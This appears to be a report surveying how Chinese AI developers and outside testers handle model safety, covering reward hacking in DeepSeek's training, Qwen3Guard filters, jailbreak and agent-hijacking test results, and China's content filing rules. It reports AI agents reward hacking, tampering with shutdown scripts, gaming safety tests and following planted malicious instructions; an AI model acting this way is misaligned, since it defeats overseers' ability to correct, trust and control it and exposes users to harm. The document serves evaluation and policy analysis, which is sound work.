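DeepSeek runs such tasks in sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can run code without affecting the rest of the system. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform called DSec that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, with stronger isolation available for sensitive jobs. The platform logs every command an agent gives and the result, so engineers can trace a change to its cause or replay a whole session. DeepSeek presents the log mainly as a way to resume interrupted training, but it could also show how an agent obtained a suspicious reward. The company later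 published a separate paper on the platform, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

By September 2026 DeepSeek was describing reward hacking as a common problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a smaller model in the V4 family, says that agents often attempt it during training and that DeepSeek responds by restricting their sandboxes and their network access, which could, for example, stop an agent from looking up a solution online. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports on a paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about agents that exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended.

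These restrictions help because an exploit that fails earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. They work only on loopholes that DeepSeek has thought to close. They protect DeepSeek's training but not users, who receive the weights without the sandbox. Better training data and rewards, however, can have a lasting effect on the model itself.

DeepSeek had a commercial reason to address reward hacking, since an agent that cheats on its training tasks is also a worse product. This may be why its technical reports discuss reward hacking openly but not refusals.

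### Alibaba's guard models

Alibaba's Qwen team has published its safety filter. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each supports 119 languages and dialects, and the licence allows commercial use. Even the largest is far smaller than V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a service could feasibly check every message with a guard model instead of relying on a keyword list.

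Qwen3Guard sorts text into three classes: safe, unsafe and controversial. Controversial text is material that some services would allow and others would block. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through. Strict mode might suit a children's learning app, while loose mode might suit a service for crime novelists.

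The guard also sorts harms into categories: violence, non-violent crime such as hacking, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political topics, copyright and, for user messages only, jailbreaks. Weapons instructions fall under violence, with no separate category for biological weapons. The political category covers the deliberate spread of false information about governments, history or public figures, which is narrower than one might expect from a Chinese company. A sincere question about Uyghur culture would pass under that definition. An operator that has to satisfy Chinese content rules would probably need something stricter.

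The Qwen team collected more than 1.19 million examples to train the guards. Some were pairs with nearly the same wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guards would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models with refusal training seldom produce dangerous answers, so the team got its unsafe examples from base models without that training. It also included written reasoning from models such as R1, whose HarmBench problems appeared in this kind of text.

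To identify "controversial" text, the team also trained two classifiers, one strict and one lenient, and had both label the same text. They labeled the text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed.

Alibaba reports its guard models' performance as F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are right, on a scale up to 100. On seven English benchmarks of user messages, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0, the smallest 88.1 and the best competitor, PolyGuard, 87.0. For its own models, Alibaba used the score from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. A real service has to choose one mode, and in a single mode the largest Qwen3Guard's published scores average about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's.

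Qwen3Guard's better mode varies by benchmark because the benchmarks apply different standards for what counts as unsafe. On Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. A guard with one fixed threshold will therefore score poorly on some benchmarks whatever its quality. This is a good reason to have a middle category between safe and unsafe, but a weaker reason to compare Qwen3Guard's best mode with a competitor's only mode.

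The lead is more convincing for models' answers. The 4-billion-parameter version in strict mode averages 83.6 across seven English benchmarks, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best competitor.

### Checking a finished answer or checking word by word

Qwen3Guard comes in two variants that act at different times. The Gen variant classifies a message or answer once it is complete. This gives it the full context, but chatbots usually display their answers as they write them. A service that checks only at the end must either keep the user waiting or, like DeepSeek's R1 filter, remove text that is already on the screen.

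The Stream variant classifies each token, usually a word or part of a word, as the model produces it, so the service can cut an answer off partway through. The drawback is that the guard has to judge unfinished text. An answer that begins by describing a poison may turn out to be a recipe for it or a first-aid guide. The Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the Gen variant. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper from outside the Qwen team, calls the Stream variant a strong baseline for StreamGuard, a competing system that tries to forecast where an unfinished answer is heading.

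Alibaba has also used Qwen3Guard during training, as a source of feedback in reinforcement learning. The Qwen team found that this made a model much safer without making it less helpful overall. Because the training changes the model's weights, its effects remain when someone downloads the model. But if Qwen3Guard doesn't recognise a request as dangerous, a model trained on its feedback may comply, and Qwen3Guard may then fail to filter out the answer.

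Alibaba has published a guard model, but that doesn't show whether it runs the model on its own chatbot, or in which mode. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with a two-layer strategy in which the Qwen team works at the level of the model and Alibaba's security team provides the other layer. This arrangement suits Alibaba because it needed security staff for its shops and cloud services long before it had a chatbot. DeepSeek had no such older business to draw on. If Alibaba's security team works mostly on the company's own services, however, someone who downloads an open Qwen model benefits only from the Qwen team's work.

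### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose a user asks for instructions for making an explosive, with a jailbreak that presents the request as a film scene. The user sends this prompt first to DeepSeek's hosted R1 service, as Guo and colleagues described it, and then to a downloaded copy of the same model.

On the hosted service, R1's refusal training acts first, but it will often fail, since jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 86% of the time. The keyword list then matches a word such as "explosive" and flags the conversation. V3 reviews the question and answer and finds that they break the standard on dangerous items, so the system retracts the exchange. About 43 of every 1,000 jailbroken questions like those in DeepSeek's test would still end in an unsafe answer.

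The downloaded copy has the same refusal training but no further safeguards. It would give about 859 unsafe answers to the same 1,000 questions, 20 times as many.

Anyone who runs a copy of a model can add a filter. A company that offers R1 to its customers, for example, could use Qwen3Guard to check both their requests and the model's answers. This protects the company against misuse by its customers, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the model at home to get harmful instructions, because that person can leave the filter out. Versions of R1 hosted by other companies may also lack DeepSeek's filter.

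Removing dangerous material from the training data would do little to stop a model from helping with ordinary explosives, since many textbooks cover the basic chemistry, but it could make a difference for rarer, more specialised knowledge.

A keyword list cannot catch an agent that tampers with its shutdown script during an ordinary task, because the user's request contains nothing to flag. A filter for agents has to check the model's actions as well as users' requests. In Concordia AI's test, the provider's guardrails reduced such tampering but did not eliminate it.

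### The layers side by side

Evidence about the other developers is patchier. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some proactive safety research into its products, but Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Both could be right if the research concerns other harms or went into other products. Moonshot removed cyber data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a sensible choice for a model with open weights. MiniMax has promised to evaluate M4 before releasing its weights. The evaluation could delay the release, but it would not by itself block harmful answers.

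All nine developers must control what their public chatbots in China produce, so each presumably runs some kind of filter. The table shows what is known about how these filters work. "Not disclosed" means the developer's main documents on a model do not mention the layer, and a dash means the question is unresolved.

| Developer and model | Dangerous data removed | Refusal training | Filter around the service | Controls on agents and internal use |
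|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | — | Yes, in the last stage of training | Keyword list, then review by V3 | Not applicable: R1 could not use tools |
| DeepSeek V4 family | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Exists; design not disclosed | Sandbox and network limits during training |
| Alibaba Qwen | Cyberattack data (Qwen4-Max) | Yes, with extra training on weapons risks (Qwen4-Max) | Qwen3Guard available to all; Alibaba's own use unclear | — |
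| Z.ai GLM | — | — | — | Some measures for internal use |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber data | — | — | — |
| ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, StepFun | — | — | — | — |

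## How the models perform in outside tests

Outsiders can test a model regardless of what its developer has published. Some tests measure capability for harm, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure refusal, meaning whether the model declines when someone asks for that kind of help. Agent hijacking is a separate danger in which an attacker turns an agent against an innocent user. Agents often have to process emails, websites or code from strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions there that make the agent, for example, send the user's private data elsewhere. This definition of agent hijacking comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

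A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses nothing may do less damage than a more powerful one that refuses most harmful requests, because it is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

### Capability for harm

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

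Chinese developers then overtook one another quickly. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro held that position, and CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the best public American models. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tests. So a developer's rank on capability depends heavily on how recently it launched a model.

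CAISI relies mainly on two cyber benchmarks. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. For Kimi K3, CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and added The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

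| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | — | — |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% or 24% | 11 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | — | 32% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48% | 38% | — |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71% | 41% | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 66% | 57% | — |

DeepSeek's 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran only part of the benchmark on V4 Pro. CAISI published an ExploitBench score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The same model's score can therefore differ by almost three points depending on the set-up, but Kimi K3's lead is eight points.

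The American models were still well ahead. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, they reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a real company would be harder.

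At DeepSeek's request, Concordia AI tested an updated V4 Pro, numbered 0813. Its results are the most detailed recent ones on a single Chinese model for biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia compared the update with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas it tested, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open model and the best closed one.

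V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with practical laboratory problems and interpreting DNA sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but didn't match the strongest models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than those of the April version. CAISI and Concordia AI have very different relationships with DeepSeek, yet neither found that DeepSeek had the most dangerous Chinese model in the second half of 2026.

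Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro had little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act secretly over long periods. The model's attempts to rewrite a shutdown script show what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which makes such scores less reliable. Concordia AI often saw this in its shutdown tests, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported it in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

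### Refusing harmful requests

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of the original R1 found a similarly high rate without the service's filter and a very low one with it. The 94% figure is therefore believable for a downloaded copy but a poor guide to DeepSeek's chatbot.

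V4 Pro was hardly better at launch. The research organisation FAR.AI found that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards in 98–100% of cases, in areas that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) also reports that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked on V4 Pro, and that anyone with API access could use it. If so, the weakness affected the API as well as downloaded copies, and DeepSeek had left a known problem unfixed.

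Concordia AI judged the 0813 update substantially safer, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area where they helped least, more than half of the loss probably remained. The update also refused harmful persuasion tasks more often than its predecessor, but clearly less often than the other companies' models.

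Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. However, GLM-5.2 never refused to build a working exploit on ten tasks from ExploitBench.

Some of the requests had an openly malicious purpose and others did not. People who look for flaws in order to fix them also build exploits, so a model that always refused to build them would be less useful to defenders. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request is not overtly malicious. This may help reconcile CAISI's results with the harsher view that Anthropic's researchers took of the later GLM-5.3, because a model could refuse most openly malicious requests and still give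 an attacker a great deal of help.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better on offensive cyber requests. UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not publish scores for ordinary harmful questions. Their finding may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot removed cyber data from that model's training.

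GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. But it answered them much more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. An answer full of mistakes would therefore count as a failure of the safeguards, although it might be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

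The comparison with American models is also weak because CAISI tested the two groups under different conditions. It tested the American models for refusals with the companies' service filters on, as the public receives them. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, because people who host their own copies would run them that way. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service could give different results. Some of the gap between the two countries' models therefore comes from the filters. The comparisons among GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 don't have this problem, because CAISI ran all three without added filters.

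### Resisting hijacked instructions

In 2025 CAISI also tested agents built on three DeepSeek models. Agents that used R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents that used the American models tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details.

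GLM-5.2 did much better the following year. CAISI gave it a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and hid attacks in all three. The attacks tried to make the model carry out four harmful tasks, and CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

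CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open models. Some caution is reasonable because the automated search covered only one harmful task in one kind of material, and a model that resists one type of attack may be vulnerable to another. But the same test included other Chinese models, so better filters on American models can't explain the difference.

Z.ai had a commercial reason to work on agent hijacking. If a company's agent obeys a stranger's instructions and gives away a password, the victim is the company's own customer, whereas any harm from a model's answer about a virus is likely to fall on someone else. A developer that sells agents to businesses could therefore take hijacking seriously while giving much less attention to biology. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, but they don't show what Z.ai's motives were.

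### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also tests many developers' models on a common set of benchmarks, which gives some evidence about companies that CAISI has studied less. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the third-quarter 2025 report, the first from Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covered 15 developers from several countries and assessed risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

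Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score, as well as a risk index for each area. The capability score comes from tests of knowledge and skill, such as solving capture-the-flag puzzles or correcting laboratory procedures. The safety score covers behavior such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. A model's index is highest when it can do a lot of harm and has weak safeguards. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices even though they were highly capable.

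Concordia AI treats dishonesty as one warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model might give false information about its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty in a test is only an indirect measure of this risk, since a model could answer truthfully and still take a harmful step during a long task.

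The first report found different patterns among the Chinese developers over the preceding year:

| Developer | Change in the risk index |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Early spike, then a decline, in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | The same pattern |
| MiniMax | The same pattern |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Steep rise in biology |

A single index makes it hard to tell what changed at a company. Tencent's index could have risen because its models learned more biology, refused less often, or both. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. A developer's index could therefore jump when the developer released its first reasoning model, even if its safety work had not changed. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax later fell while capability was generally rising, which suggests that their safeguards had improved.

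Over the year, the highest index recorded so far across all 15 developers rose by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that the trends had diverged in the first quarter, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

One plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against than loss of control. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach a model to refuse them, but loss of control can begin during an ordinary task that the model has no reason to refuse. Customers and regulators are also more likely to notice a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon than an agent that quietly ignores a limit.

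Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In an update on 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices rose much faster than in the first report. Models became considerably better at cyberattacks that summer, but the new version may also measure risk differently, so the old and new figures may not be comparable.

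### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT has tested Chinese models since April 2024 and has better access to the industry than any foreign tester. Its first benchmark included questions about a desire for power and hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that a May 2025 update covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination test produced them more than 10% of the time. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, first took the update's focus on hallucinations as a sign that CAICT had narrowed its work, but corrected himself when he found its tests of coding models.

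Those tests, from July 2025, covered nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. Testers without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real damage without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite supplied code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. They rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks, according to AI Safety in China.

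These results are serious, but CAICT, a Chinese state institute, did not say which company's models received which rating. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models tested were and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Even that doesn't show whether Alibaba did well or badly. If only five of its nine models were in the two upper classes, then all six of the other companies' models were too, and Alibaba had the best record of the three. If all nine were, then only two of the other six were, and neither of the other companies had a worse record than Alibaba. Both of DeepSeek's models could have been high risk, or neither of them.

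CAICT has named the company behind a model in at least one case. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning involved sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a new type of "content security risk", which suggests it meant the content side of *anquan*. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had a rate of harmful output that rose by 200% under attack. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the rate for R1 without its filter rose by even more, but that isn't enough to identify the unnamed model as R1.

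CAICT may keep results anonymous because it needs companies to take part. It recruits them partly through China's AI Industry Alliance, and a company might refuse to register if it expected to fail publicly. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to sign up for tests in June and July that covered coding models, agents and AI smartphones, among other things. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Customers could use the certificates to see which products passed, but a company without one might have failed or not applied.

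### Why the rankings disagree

Outside test results conflict most clearly on DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAISI found in July 2026 that Z.ai's model was better protected than DeepSeek's, while Concordia AI found in November that DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open models when its guardrails were on.

| Tester and measure | What it tested | Order of the Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
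| UK AISI and CAISI, cyber capability | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | Moonshot above Z.ai |
| CAISI, cyber capability | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai above DeepSeek |
| CAISI, biology refusals and hijacking | Downloaded weights without added filters | Z.ai above DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Concordia AI, overall safety | V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails | DeepSeek level with or above comparable open models |
| CAICT, coding-model risk | 15 open models | Not published |

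The filters explain much of this conflict. CAISI tested the models without them, while Concordia AI's more favourable finding applies to a service that has them. Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails. By the time of the later test, DeepSeek had also updated V4 Pro and Z.ai had moved on to GLM-5.3. Both results could therefore be correct. The tests without filters are more relevant to a company choosing a model to run on its own servers, and the tests with filters are more relevant to someone using DeepSeek's service.

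The Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Z.ai above DeepSeek. However, its grades rest largely on published material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the index adds little to the evidence on how the two companies' models behave.

Each tester has interests that could affect its work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for its assessment. CAICT belongs to a ministry that wants China's AI industry to grow. But Concordia AI published some embarrassing findings about DeepSeek, and CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with strong resistance to hijacking. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4, so it couldn't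 choose them to suit the results.

A tester's choice of which models to compare can affect the results more than bias in the scoring. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek with four American models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Concordia AI's first monitoring report, only these two companies' models consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 kinds of jailbreak, so CAISI had compared DeepSeek with the two developers whose models resisted jailbreaks best. Across all the models it tested, Concordia AI found that open and closed models were about equally safe, except in biology, where open models scored notably lower.

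Testers also disagree about what counts as a good answer. CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, which they did four times as often as the American models. CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. An answer about Chinese politics that CAISI marks down could therefore score well in a Chinese evaluation. Testers should disagree much less about how models ought to handle questions on bomb-making.

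Even within one subject, a company could look careful or careless depending on which questions a tester uses. Concordia AI used two sets of harmful biology questions in 2025. On one set, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, but on the other only 15% did.

Testers also count successful attacks differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an American AI security company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. For biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allows many attempts can therefore make the same model look far less safe.

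Language may also matter, because developers might do more refusal training in Chinese or English than in other languages. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not report scores by language. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without its filter did about as well across 50 languages as in Chinese and English, so language probably explains less of the disagreement than filters do. But an average over 50 languages could hide a few in which the model rarely refuses.

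Hosted models can also change after a test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A downloaded model's weights do not change unless someone alters them, so other researchers can repeat a test on the same model months later. That makes Chinese open models easier to check than closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or ByteDance's Doubao, and may be one reason so much of the named evidence concerns DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

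## How China's content rules produce guardrails

Before any of the nine developers opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, officials test the model, mostly for the content of its answers. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns the Measures into test questions and pass marks.

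### What the Measures require

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, through an app or API. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A developer can therefore train a model and let its own engineers use it for months without filing anything. Products sold only abroad are also exempt.

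A provider is legally responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates. A website that hosts other people's posts can at least blame the users who wrote them, but a chatbot company has no one else to blame for an answer. This gives it a strong reason to control the model's output in advance.

Providers must get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent to use personal information, and work to make the data more accurate and diverse. Those that employ people to label data must write clear labeling rules and check samples of the labels.

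Output must uphold "core socialist values". The Measures prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or contains false and harmful information. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

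Providers must also protect users by keeping their conversations confidential, collecting no unnecessary personal information, guarding against addiction among minors and running a complaints channel. But if a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. This rule would apply to a user planning a cyberattack, but it does not require the provider to find out beforehand how much its model could help an attacker.

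### Filing, step by step

The Measures require a security assessment and filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, says that in practice this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public. Companies usually start with an older procedure, the 2022 algorithm registration, which is largely a formality, but the filing for generative AI is much harder.

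The Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for filing a large model. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and gets a form. It then assesses its own model and assembles the documents, which include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also prepares test accounts for officials, some with the service's added review filter and some without, so they can see what the model does by itself.

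Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the province approves, the national CAC repeats both checks. If the company passes, it gets a filing number. Otherwise, it has to file again.

A business that builds a public app on someone else's filed model registers with the local office and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, because the model's developer already has. This makes a filed model easier to sell to Chinese businesses.

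By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. Officials in Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months by February, partly by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

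Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who had observed that many companies merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 supported Sheehan's view, describing repeated rounds of testing and further training before a launch. One said a company can't really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may have to keep doing this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders can't tell how often it makes a company change its model.

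Officials don't publish their tests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content is the top priority. The interviewees' accounts are more than two years old and sometimes contradicted one another. The CAC now handles many more filings, so its reviews may have become more routine.

After a product launches, inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The CAC also runs campaigns against products that break the rules. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). China had only 2,200 filed services and registered apps by the end of October. If the CAC counted each product once, at least 11,800 of the products it acted against were neither filed nor registered, so most were probably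 obscure products rather than those of the nine leading developers.

### The pass marks

The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025. "GB/T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but TC260, the committee behind it, wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full text into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

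The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. A company tests its model with three sets of questions.

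| Purpose of the questions | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of them |
| Check whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Check whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 90% mark is in the main text, and the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. CSET cautions that it is unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

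A chatbot that refused every question would produce almost no forbidden content and would refuse everything it should, but it would completely fail the third test, which limits refusals.

Suppose a company's model passes the first test by giving acceptable answers to 940 of 1,000 questions (94%). It refuses 276 of the 300 questions it should refuse (92%), nine short of the required 285. It also refuses six of 300 harmless questions, well below the limit of 15. After more refusal training, the model refuses 291 of the questions it should refuse (97%), but it also refuses 24 of the harmless ones (8%) and so fails that test. The company now has to teach the model to distinguish harmless questions from similar ones it should refuse, which takes more carefully chosen examples than training it to refuse.

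The harmless questions must cover some subjects that a cautious company might prefer to avoid, including China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A model loses marks if it refuses to discuss them or says something forbidden. The safest response is an unobjectionable answer, even if it contains little information.

This may explain why Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models gave stock replies when the China Media Project asked about Uyghur cultural programmes. The project also reported that Z.ai's model, when asked about democratisation in Taiwan, denied that Taiwan had democratised. Qwen3 gave a more useful answer to the Uyghur question under the same standard, which shows that developers have some room for choice.

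### What a company builds to pass

The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that cover all 31 risks. The company must update its question banks monthly and retest the model after important changes.

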